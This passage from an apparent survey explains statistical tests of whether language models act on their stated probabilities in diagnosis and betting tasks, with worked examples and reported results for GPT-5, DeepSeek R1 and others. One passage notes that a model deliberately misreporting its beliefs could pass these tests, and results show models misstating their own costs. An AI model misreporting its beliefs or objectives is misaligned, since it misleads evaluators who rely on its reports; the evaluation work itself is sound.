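| 0.19 | −0.05 | 45% | 41% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.30 | +0.50 | 88% | 90% | 100% | 43% |
| 0.48 | +1.40 | >99% | 72% | 100% | 39% |
| 0.70 | +2.50 | >99% | 35% | 100% | 42% |

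System A's share drops from 9% to 6% between probabilities of 0.06 and 0.11. The standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the drop could easily be noise. Between 0.30 and 0.48 the share drops from 90% to 72%, which is 3.3 standard errors. This drop counts as a reversal because it exceeds the threshold of about 2.4 standard errors, which corrects for the column's six comparisons between neighbouring levels. If the runs cover several patients, the tester should get the standard errors from the clustered bootstrap.

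She shouldn't fail a system just because its observed share drops at some step, since the prediction is about its true choice shares. A noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 1 has true shares that rise at every step, but with 100 runs per level, its observed shares would still drop somewhere in the column a little under half the time.

A real reversal may also have a sensible explanation. In Pauker and Kassirer's analysis, a physician should treat without testing once the disease is probable enough. System A's decline above 0.30 would make sense if it assumed that such patients go straight to treatment. To rule this out, the tester can state in the prompt that nobody receives treatment without a positive test. If the decline persists, no cost ratio can explain it.

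### Flat responses

System C acts about 40% of the time at every probability level. The difference in this share between the lowest and highest levels is 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.15, while the noisy maximiser's share rises by 0.97. Since the levels lie on both sides of the threshold, System C is insensitive, or almost insensitive, to the probability.

System B is harder to interpret. It may order the test for everybody regardless of probability, but a strict maximiser with a cost ratio of 60 would produce the same column, because its threshold of 1/61, or about 0.016, is below the lowest probability tested. The prompt gives a ratio of 4, but the system may consider a missed disease much worse than that. To distinguish these explanations, the tester should add lower probabilities, ending with a patient who certainly doesn't have the disease. For that patient, ordering the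 test costs 1 and not ordering it costs nothing, so no cost ratio justifies the test. For a system that never orders the test, the tester should add a patient who certainly has the disease.

### When the probability is the system's own

If the prompt gives only the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, the tester cannot set the probability of the severe outcome. She can ask the system to estimate it in a separate conversation, sort the patients by these estimates, and check whether the system acts more often when its estimate is higher. If it doesn't, the problem may be in the choices or in the estimates.

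In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues worked out what a tester can learn from stated probabilities, choices and true outcomes without knowing the system's utilities. They ask whether any near-rational agent could hold the stated probability as its real belief and still make the observed choices. By a near-rational agent they mean a *perturbed utility maximiser*, their name for the class of noisy maximisers that includes the logit model. Such an agent maximises

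$$\sum_a q_a\,EU_a(b) - C(q)$$

where $q_a$ is the probability that it takes action $a$, $b$ is its belief, $EU_a(b)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ under that belief, and $C$ is the penalty. The penalty must be strictly convex, which means that its slope keeps increasing.

With two options, a strictly convex penalty $C(q)$ is enough to derive monotonicity, meaning that the agent acts more often as disease becomes more probable. Let $q$ be the share of the time the agent acts, and let $g$ be the expected cost of not acting minus the expected cost of acting. Apart from a constant, the agent maximises $qg - C(q)$, so it chooses the $q$ at which the slope of $C$ equals $g$. A higher probability of disease makes $g$ larger, and because the slope of $C$ increases with $q$, $q$ must rise too. This holds for any strictly convex penalty, so the tester doesn't need a formula for the noise.

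### The sufficiency test

A system might state a 0.20 probability of disease for each of 100 patients, yet order the test for only 50 of them. If 0.20 reflects everything the system has inferred about each patient's disease, the tested and untested patients should be equally likely to be sick. If 15 of the tested patients turn out to be sick but only 5 of the untested ones, the system's choices contain information about the disease that the stated probability leaves out, even though that probability is right on average, since 20 of the 100 are sick.

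A stated probability is *sufficient* if, among cases with the same stated probability, the action gives no further information about the true outcome. Any perturbed utility maximiser that reports its real belief will pass this test, because the patient's details can affect its choice only through that belief. A sufficient probability can still be inaccurate. If 30 of the tested and 30 of the untested patients turned out to be sick, the stated 0.20 would be badly wrong but still sufficient.

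A failure can come from noisy reports as well as from the agent knowing more than it reports, which is how Yamin and colleagues interpret it. Suppose the system's real belief is 0.10 for half of the 100 patients and 0.30 for the other half, both beliefs are accurate, and it tests every patient for whom its belief is above 0.20. If its reports are 0.10 too high for the first 50 patients and 0.10 too low for the rest, it reports 0.20 for everybody, and the counts are again 5 and 15. Errors of this size are realistic, since when Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same probability repeatedly, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging several reports per patient would reduce the problem.

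Yamin and colleagues recalibrated each stated probability to better match the true frequency of disease. The recalibrated probabilities still failed the test in every case, and the estimated amount of missing information rose in 15 of 16 comparisons. This kind of recalibration gives every patient with a stated probability of 0.20 the same new number, so it cannot separate those the system treats differently. It can also merge patients whose stated probabilities differed.

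### Cyclic monotonicity

A system that acts and reports at random also passes the sufficiency test, so the tester must also check that the system's choices respond to the stated probability. With two options, the system should not act less often as that probability rises. With three options, such as diagnosing a disease, ruling it out or deferring, the share of deferrals may rise and then fall as the disease becomes more probable, so the tester needs a condition that covers the whole mix of choices.

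Imagine several patients, with a different belief about each, and record the agent's mix of choice probabilities for every one. Now move each mix to the next patient, and the last patient's mix to the first. Each mix was the best one for its original patient. The penalties add up to the same total after the move, because the mixes are the same. The move therefore cannot raise the total expected utility:

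$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(b_m)\cdot v(b_m)\;\ge\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(b_m)\cdot v(b_{m+1})$$

Here $q(b_m)$ is the mix at belief $b_m$, $v(b_m)$ lists the expected utility of each action at that belief, and $b_{M+1}$ is $b_1$. This condition is called *cyclic monotonicity* and has to hold for every such loop of beliefs.

Cyclic monotonicity becomes much simpler when there are only two states, sick and healthy. Let $d_a$ be the utility of action $a$ if the patient is sick minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The score of a mix of actions is the average of the $d_a$, weighted by the choice probabilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that cyclic monotonicity holds exactly when this score never falls as the probability of disease rises. For a perturbed utility maximiser, the score must also rise whenever an increase in that probability changes the mix.

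In the screening problem, $d_a$ is 1 for testing, which has a cost of 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for a sick one, and $-r$ for holding back. If the system tests a share $q$ of patients, the score is $q - r(1-q) = q(1+r) - r$, which rises only when $q$ does. With two options, the condition is therefore the same as the simple test from the start of this section.

### The signed margin in a three-bin example

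Suppose the tester sorts the patients into three bins by stated probability, and the system tests 10%, 55% and 85% of them, from the lowest bin to the highest. Only the relative sizes of the $d_a$ matter, so she can set $d$ to 0 for holding back and 1 for testing. The score in each bin is then the share tested, which rises by 0.45 and then 0.30. The *signed margin* is the smallest rise, counting a fall as negative, so here it is 0.30. If the shares were 10%, 85% and 55%, the changes would be +0.75 and −0.30, and the margin would be −0.30, which is a violation.

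Adding the option to defer makes the calculation less obvious:

| Bin | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Let $d$ be 0 for ruling the disease out and 1 for diagnosing it, and let $\delta$ be its unknown value for deferring. The scores are $0.10+0.20\delta$, $0.20+0.50\delta$ and $0.70+0.20\delta$. They rise by $0.10+0.30\delta$ and then by $0.50-0.30\delta$. The tester chooses the $\delta$ most favourable to the system, which is the one that makes the smaller rise as large as possible. This happens when the two rises are equal, at $\delta = 2/3$, and gives a margin of 0.30. Although deferrals went up from 20% to 50% and back down to 20%, the choices are consistent with a perturbed utility maximiser.

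Yamin and colleagues find the best values with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. They also try every assignment of 0 and 1 to the actions, because they assume nothing about the system's utilities. A system that tests healthy patients and not sick ones can therefore also get a positive margin, because its choices fit perverse utilities. An evaluator who knows that the medical test is meant for sick patients should fix the order of the $d_a$ in advance.

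With three actions, the tester needs at least four bins. With only three bins, some choice of $d_a$ always prevents both scores from falling, so the margin can never be negative. The example above therefore illustrates the calculation but could not have produced a violation. Yamin and colleagues used five bins.

### What the two conditions establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity both hold if and only if the observed combinations of stated probability, outcome and action could come from an agent that has the stated probability as its real belief and chooses by expected utility minus a convex penalty. The slope of the penalty may stay constant over a stretch, so the result also covers the strict maximiser, whose penalty is zero.

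In the two-option example, suppose the bins have stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, and the system tests 10%, 55% and 85% of the patients in them. At a cost ratio of 4, the expected-cost gaps are −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Such an agent needs a penalty whose slope is −0.5 at a share of 0.10, 0.5 at 0.55 and 2.5 at 0.85. These slopes increase with the share, so a convex penalty can have them. But at a cost ratio of 1, the gaps are −0.8, −0.4 and 0.4, which also increase, so a different convex penalty explains the same choices equally well. A system can therefore pass both conditions without its choices showing how much weight it gives a missed disease.

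Passing does not prove that the system believes what it states either. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to falsify the report, and say their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. For example, a system that always states half the probability it believes can pass. If it believes a patient's risk is 0.30, it states 0.15. Its choices depend only on its belief, which can be recovered by doubling the stated probability, so the stated probability is sufficient. The system also acts more often as the stated probability rises. Comparing 0.15 with the true disease rate would show that it is too low, but would not distinguish this system from an honest one that underestimates the risk. A system that gives too much weight to small probabilities can also pass.

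### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real datasets, and the other two from probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task with five repetitions. The prompts stated no costs. The researchers asked each model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, and they counted "cannot decide" as a deferral.

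They measured sufficiency in two ways. The first was conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the action adds about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It was clearly above zero in all 16 pairings of model and task, so every pairing failed. For the second, they trained a statistical model to predict the disease from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action clearly reduced the prediction error in 8 of the 16 pairings.

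| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Average signed margin | Tasks with a clearly positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 0.063 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 0.052 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. In the example with 100 patients, predicting 0.20 for everybody gives an average squared error of 0.16, while predicting 0.30 for the tested patients and 0.10 for the others gives 0.15, a reduction of about 6%. So an average reduction of 5% or 6% can occur even when tested patients are three times as likely to be sick as untested patients with the same stated probability. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. For DeepSeek R1, the reduction was 22% on heart disease and close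 to zero or negative on the other three tasks.

The two measures may disagree partly for statistical reasons. The five answers about each patient share the same true outcome and often the same action, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers accounted for this when they trained and checked their prediction models by keeping all the answers about a patient together. They do not mention a similar precaution for the mutual-information test, so it could overstate the dependence.

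The monotonicity margin was clearly positive in 9 pairings. In 6 more, the confidence interval included zero but no negative values. The only violation was Llama 4 Scout on fever, with a margin of −0.011, or about one percentage point. The inconclusive results are not surprising because, with 1,000 answers in five bins, a choice share near one half has a standard error of at least 0.035, which makes a margin of 0.05 hard to distinguish from zero.

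Llama 4 Scout's results on crying infants show why a tester needs both conditions. It had the study's largest margin, 0.27, so its choices moved strongly with its stated probabilities. But it also had the largest estimated mutual information, 0.42, so its choices contained a lot of information about the infants that those probabilities didn't.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent with one another. They asked for a patient's risk with one attribute left out, then for the risk at each value of that attribute and the probability of each value. The average of the separate risks, weighted by those probabilities, should equal the overall risk. The models missed it by substantially more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this one. A tester therefore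 has to check separately whether a model's probabilities are coherent and whether its choices follow them.

### Betting against a stated probability

The tests above let the system have any decision threshold. If the tester knows where the threshold should be, she can check whether each choice is on the correct side of it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, did this with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If the price of a "yes" bet implies a probability of 0.45, the bet makes money on average only if the true probability is higher, so the market price sets the decision threshold.

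Seven models gave probabilities for 366 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and were then asked to bet up to $100 at the market price. In one condition, the model had to maximise its expected money, so it should bet everything on the side it considered underpriced. In the other, it had to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, so it should bet less. If it believes the probability of "yes" is $p$ and the price $m$ is lower, it should bet a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of its money on "yes". For example, with a belief of 0.35 and a price of 0.25, it should bet $13.33.

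The models first bet on a fair coin for which the market gave heads a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. All except Gemma 2 9B picked the right side every time, so most could do the task when the probability was obvious. One worked example in the logarithmic version of this prompt wrongly recommended $13.30 for a bet on "no" where the formula gives $40. This error may have distorted the size of some bets, but it does not change which side is correct.

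On the real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time. In the logarithmic condition, most models' bets were further from their own best bets than a bet of zero would have been.

The models saw the market price only when they bet and could reasonably have learned from it, but this would not normally reverse a bet. A model that estimates 0.70 and sees a price of 0.45 might lower its estimate to 0.55, which is still above the price, so it should bet less but on the same side. Noise in the stated probabilities better explains some of the mismatches, especially where the estimate and price are close. However, a model that picked sides at random would match its stated probability about half the time, so noise alone can't explain a mismatch in most cases.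 The directions of the bets in the two conditions also had a correlation of about 0.9, which suggests that the models were consistently following something other than the stated probability.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when wrong answers carried a penalty. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalty was so high that declining would have been better.

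### Monotonicity without a known threshold

Two further experiments by Pal and colleagues had no correct threshold, so they tested only for monotonicity. In one, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. The experiment tested whether they searched more often when their confidence was low. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the experiment tested whether the model defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones.

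For each model, the researchers sorted the questions into ten bins by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching, or how often it kept its answer when a user challenged it. A score of +1 means the rate rose from each bin to the next. The search scores were mostly positive but moderate, and a few were close to zero. Under challenge, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two GPT models were the most consistent under challenge, but they had bet against their stated probabilities more often than not, so a good result on one type of decision does not show that a model will do well on another.

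Rank correlation tests for monotonicity but ignores the size of the response, so a rate that rises steadily from 90% to 99% scores the same as one that rises steadily from 0% to 100%. It is also noisy with ten bins. If confidence had no effect, a score anywhere between about −0.65 and +0.65 would be unsurprising on a single dataset. A tester should report the choice shares alongside the score.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration did little to predict whether a model acted on its stated probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap between stated confidence and action, and think both probably apply. Their methods may fail to measure the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no stable confidence to measure.

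### Probabilities shown as a history of outcomes

Showing a system past outcomes is a third way to give it a probability, between stating the probability and describing the evidence. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared this method with stated probabilities in 20 language models and 360 people. Some prompts stated the probabilities and payoffs for each option, such as a 70% chance of $100. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the system to work out the odds.

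The models formed two groups. Reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through mathematical problems, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with that agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1. For four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), it was below 0.5. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described payoffs as gains or losses.

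When the prompt showed histories instead of numbers, the choices of all seven of these models moved away from those of the payoff maximiser. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open models also changed a lot, including those trained for reasoning. So a system that responds well to "a 20% chance of disease" may respond poorly to the same information presented as past cases.

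Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of options and did not raise the probability in steps, so their study measures how closely choices match a payoff maximiser's, rather than whether they change monotonically with probability. A tester could combine the two ideas in the screening problem by replacing the stated probability with a list of 50 similar patients, of whom 3, 15 or 35 had the disease (rates of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.70).

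She should fix these counts herself, because randomly drawn histories can change which option is the right choice. One pair in the study offered 100 with probability 0.33 or 96 with probability 0.34. The expected payoffs are 33 and 32.64, so the first option is slightly better. But with a random history of 20 payoffs from each option, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 15. The second option will look better almost half the time, and a system that chooses it on that evidence has not made a mistake.

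## Inferring the costs a system acts on

Even if a system passes every monotonicity test, the results may not show how much worse it treats missing a disease than ordering an unnecessary medical test. When a prompt states no costs, the system has to supply its own, and a hospital that plans to use it would want to know them.

A single choice can't reveal the costs a system acts on. Suppose a system orders the kidney test for a patient. It may put the chance of disease at 5% and treat a missed case as 30 times as bad as a needless test, or it may put the chance at 60% and treat the two errors as equally bad. Ordering the test has the lower expected cost either way, so an observer who doesn't know the system's probability can't tell which costs it used.

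If the tester knows the system's probability, each choice sets a bound on the system's cost ratio. A strict maximiser that acts at a probability of 0.20 has a cost ratio of at least 4, because its threshold for acting can't be higher than 0.20. If it holds back at 0.10, its cost ratio is at most 9. More choices at probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20 would narrow the range. The implied cost ratio is the one that best explains all the choices given the elicited probabilities. The tester can estimate it by searching for a threshold or fitting a logit model.

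### Searching for the best threshold

The tester asks the system for a probability for each patient, asks for a decision in a separate conversation, and sorts the patients by probability. Here are ten invented ones:

| Elicited probability | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | hold | hold | act | hold | hold | act | act | hold | act | act |

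No threshold reproduces all ten choices, because the system tests a patient at 0.08 but not one at 0.27. She tries a threshold in each gap between neighbouring patients and counts the choices on the wrong side. A threshold between 0.06 and 0.08 gets three patients wrong, those at 0.11, 0.14 and 0.27. One between 0.14 and 0.18 gets only two wrong, and no other gap does as well. She takes the midpoint, 0.16, and converts it to a cost ratio:

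$$r = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*} = \frac{0.84}{0.16} = 5.25$$

Any threshold between 0.14 and 0.18 fits equally well, so she should also report the range, which is 4.6 to 6.1.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions an observer needs to find a strict maximiser's threshold to within $\epsilon$. The number is roughly proportional to $1/(f\epsilon)$, where $f$ is the density of cases with probabilities near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $f$ is 1, and finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes on the order of 1,000.

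If the outcome is certain in every case, no number of decisions is enough to infer the costs a system acts on. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this person, however they weighed public health against freedom of movement. A government's decisions show how it weighs the two when the traveller might be infected, such as when they have some symptoms and no test result.

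An error in the estimated threshold changes the inferred cost ratio more when the threshold is low. An error of 0.01 either way puts the ratio between 0.96 and 1.04 if the estimate is 0.50, but between about 16 and 24 if it is 0.05.

### Fitting a logit model

Counting mismatches ignores their size. If the threshold is 0.16, failing to test a patient at 0.60 is a much stranger choice than failing to test one at 0.17, but each counts as one mismatch. The logit model takes this difference into account.

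The expected-cost gap is $p\,c_{FN}-(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, which rearranges to $-c_{FP}+(c_{FP}+c_{FN})p$. If the tester measures costs in units that make the sensitivity equal to 1, a noisy maximiser's choices follow

$$\Pr(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta p)}}, \qquad \alpha=-c_{FP}, \quad \beta=c_{FP}+c_{FN}$$

The system acts half the time where $\alpha+\beta p=0$. That happens at $p=-\alpha/\beta$, which equals $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, the decision threshold.

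Suppose a system acts in 30% of runs at a probability of 0.10 and in 70% at 0.20. The tester can fit the model by hand:

1. She converts each share $q$ to log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$. This gives −0.847 for 30% and +0.847 for 70%.
2. The log-odds rise by 1.695 while the probability rises by 0.10, so the slope $\beta$ is 16.95.
3. The intercept $\alpha$ is $-0.847-16.95\times0.10$, or −2.54.
4. The crossing point is $2.54/16.95$, or 0.15.
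5. The implied cost ratio is $0.85/0.15$, or 5.67.

With two probabilities, the curve passes exactly through both shares. With more, it usually can't, so the tester uses maximum likelihood, choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed choices most probable. A program finds these values by maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the system's actual choices. With 100 runs at each probability, the curve above has a log-likelihood of −122.2. A curve with the same slope but a cost ratio of 9 predicts shares of 50% and 84% and has a log-likelihood of −137.0, so it fits much worse. If the runs are independent, a 95% interval for the cost ratio is about 5.0 to 6.6.

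Yamin and colleagues used a logit fit of this kind to recover cost ratios in their triage study. Smolin and Wilder used a formula in which the log-odds of acting depend on the log-odds of the disease instead of its probability. Fitted to the same shares, this formula crosses one half at a probability of 0.143, which gives a cost ratio of 6.0. The two formulas' estimates differ more when the tested probabilities are far apart, so the tester should include some close to the threshold.

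### Why only ratios come out

The fit above also gives separate costs of 2.54 for a false positive and 14.4 for a false negative. These numbers measure the costs relative to the noise, because the system would act in the same share of runs if both costs and the noise were ten times as large. Only the ratio of the two costs describes how the system trades one error against the other. In statistical terms, the choices *identify* the ratio but not the costs.

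If a system acts in every trial, a tester can't infer even the ratio of the costs, only a lower limit for it. That limit is 49 if the lowest probability in the test is 0.02. In the logit model, raising the cost of a false negative always makes the observed choices slightly more probable, so no value fits best. The fitting program eventually stops and reports a large number that depends on its settings. A tester who gets a very large cost ratio, such as 40,000, should check whether the system ever chose not to act.

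A perfect strict maximiser causes a milder version of this problem. If it never acts at 0.14 or below and always acts at 0.18 or above, a steeper curve always fits better, so the fitted slope grows without limit. But the crossing point still lies between 0.14 and 0.18, so the cost ratio remains usable.

### Errors in the elicited probabilities

Both methods assume that the elicited probability is the one the system acts on. If a system with a threshold of 0.15 reports half of each probability it acts on, its choices will appear to switch at 0.075. The tester will infer a cost ratio of 12.3 instead of 5.67, and she cannot detect the error from the choices alone.

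Random errors can also bias the estimate. Suppose a strict maximiser has a threshold of 0.15, and its beliefs average 0.30 across patients with a standard deviation of 0.20. Its reports contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, about as much as real models show when asked the same question repeatedly. Some reports are low only because the error was negative, so the belief behind a low report is on average closer to 0.30 than the report is. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the average belief lies a fifth of the way from the report to 0.30. The system therefore acts half the time when its report is 0.1125, because the average belief at that report is 0.15, and the implied cost ratio is 7.9.

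Averaging five reports for each patient, as Yamin and colleagues did in their 16,000-prompt benchmark, would lower this estimate to about 6.0. The bias disappears if the average belief equals the threshold and reverses if the average belief is below it.

How much a single stated probability can be trusted depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on one stated probability with predictions based on a belief inferred from all of a model's other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary.

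### Implied costs in four diagnosis tasks

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues estimated the implied costs of the same four models, on the same four diagnosis tasks, as in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so they used a logit model with three actions:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-L_{a'}}}$$

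Here $L_a$ is the expected cost of action $a$ under the elicited probability $p$. It is $(1-p)c_{FP}$ for diagnosing, $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling out, and a fixed cost $c_D$ for deferring. The choices identify two ratios, $c_{FN}/c_{FP}$ and $c_D/c_{FP}$.

A strict maximiser with three actions has two probability thresholds. If a false positive costs 1, a false negative 5.67 and a deferral 0.40, it should rule the disease out below a probability of 0.07, diagnose it above 0.60, and defer in between. Raising the cost of deferral brings the thresholds together, and once that cost exceeds 0.85, deferral is never the best option.

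The baseline prompt gave only the clinical evidence. In some tasks, models given this prompt deferred so often that too few choices remained to estimate the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs well. The prompt's wording may have encouraged deferral, because a model could answer that it was unable to decide when the evidence was incomplete, without considering the cost of deferring.

To measure how well the fitted costs described each model, Yamin and colleagues calculated a consistency score, the percentage of patients for whom the model chose the best action given its elicited probability and the fitted costs. They repeated the fitting and scoring with three other prompts, which added the true probability from the data, the model's own probability from another conversation, or a set of costs to use.

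| Model | Baseline | True probability supplied | Own probability supplied | Costs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

Supplying a probability raised every model's average score, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Llama 4 Scout's score on heart disease rose from 49.5% to 100% when the prompt included the model's own probability. On diabetes, the score of GPT-5 with minimal effort fell from 98.6% to 72.0%.

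### Whether the consistency score is too generous

The score is generous mainly because a system can do well on it without responding to the probability at all. It is also calculated on the same choices used to fit the costs, but overfitting probably contributes little, because the fit has only two free ratios and they must be the same for every patient in a task.

The share of choices that match the best rule can be the same for a system that responds to the risk and one that ignores it. The system that acts in 30% of runs at a probability of 0.10 and 70% at 0.20 has a fitted cost ratio of 5.67. At that ratio, the best rule is to hold back at 0.10 and act at 0.20, which matches 70% of its choices. A second system ignores the risk and acts in 70% of runs at both probabilities. Any cost ratio above 9 makes acting the best choice at both, which also matches 70% of its choices.

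The tester therefore needs a baseline to compare the score with. A simple one is how often the system makes its most common choice, which is 50% of the time for the responsive system and 70% for the unresponsive one. Another option is the economist Daniel McFadden's likelihood ratio index, which SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* likens to the R-squared of ordinary regression. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a model with only an intercept, which ignores the probability. It is 0.12 for the responsive system and 0 for the unresponsive one.

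Yamin and colleagues report their consistency scores without a baseline of this kind, so the scores for the baseline prompt are hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5 with minimal effort could have reached 98.6% on diabetes by deferring almost every time.

The score is also too strict, because it counts every choice of the worse option as inconsistent, however close the options are. The responsive system above is a perfect noisy maximiser but scores only 70%, so a score of 61% or 75% is not evidence against noisy maximisation.

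When the prompt states the costs, the tester does not need to fit them. In their 16,000-prompt benchmark, Yamin and colleagues compare each decision with the best one under the stated costs and the probability given in the same answer. The "costs supplied" column above is more lenient because it uses costs refitted to the new choices. A model that consistently applies a cost ratio of 2 when the prompt specifies 5 can still score 100% in that column.

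When the prompt states no costs, the tester can fit them on some patients and calculate the score on others. Fitting them under one wording and calculating the score under another is a harder test for the system. Smolin and Wilder did something similar when they predicted decisions under wordings left out of the fitting.

Even good predictions for new patients wouldn't show that a system weighs costs. The clinic that tests patients by age also has an implied cost ratio, and McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that researchers can use, or misuse, logit models without any theory of choice behind them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) says that if a system reasons with costs, the trade-off should affect its decision in the right direction and by the right amount. The trade-off should also be recoverable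 from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, and a cost ratio inferred from choices can't show whether it is.

### Self-reported costs

A tester could also ask the system directly for its costs. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, once for the task in general and once for individual patients. They then calculated how often the model's decisions were best under the costs it stated.

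| Model | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for each patient | Fitted costs (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

Fitted costs should match a model's decisions better than self-reported costs because they are estimated from those decisions, but for GPT-5 with minimal effort and DeepSeek R1 the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. All four models tended to report a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs than their decisions implied. On diabetes, the self-reported costs of GPT-5 with minimal effort matched none of its decisions. This would happen if it deferred almost every time but reported a deferral cost that made deferring a bad choice.

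Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models do not describe their own objectives accurately. However, their prompts asked what the costs *should* be, and the general version framed the question as one about designing a decision-support system. A doctor might sincerely answer that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still practise less cautiously than that implies. The researchers could have tested self-knowledge more directly by asking the models to predict their own decisions.

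### Prompting for a particular set of costs

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use, then refitted the costs to see how far they had moved. They measured the shift on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no change from the baseline and 1 means an exact match with the prompt. If the baseline cost ratio is 2 and the prompt specifies 8, a refitted ratio of 4 scores 0.5, because the ratio has doubled once and needed to double twice.

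Most ratios moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high effort was the most likely to land on target (a score between 0.8 and 1.2), GPT-5 with minimal effort was the most likely to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Some ratios moved away from the target. This happened in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high effort and 25% for GPT-5 with minimal effort, and it happened most often for DeepSeek R1. The ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs moved away from the target more often than the deferral ratio did.

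Some of these wrong-way movements may be estimation error. If the baseline ratio is already 4.5 and the prompt specifies 5, a refitted ratio of 4.3 scores −0.43, even though a change of 0.2 could easily be noise. A tester should choose targets well away from the baseline, so that a movement in the wrong direction is less likely to be noise.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt

If a model's choices combine beliefs with costs, changing either should have a predictable effect. Yamin and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that always takes the best action under its beliefs and costs. They gave it a model's elicited probabilities and baseline costs, changed one or both, and calculated how much this would reduce the agent's total cost. They then compared this reduction with the one the real model achieved after a prompt. They calculated both reductions using the patients' true conditions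 and the same benchmark costs.

| Prompt given to the real model | Change made to the simulated agent | Correlation between predicted and actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to use | Costs replaced by those in the prompt | 0.56 |
| Costs to use | Costs replaced by those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| True probability | Probabilities replaced by the true ones | −0.26 |
| True probability | Probabilities replaced, and costs replaced by those fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

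The correlation of 0.56 reflects a real prediction, because the simulation uses nothing from the model's choices after the prompt. The correlation rises to 0.91 when the simulation uses costs fitted to those choices, which suggests that most of the error came from models adopting the requested costs only partly. But since the second simulation predicts the effect of the same choices its costs were fitted to, the 0.91 shows how well costs can describe those choices afterwards.

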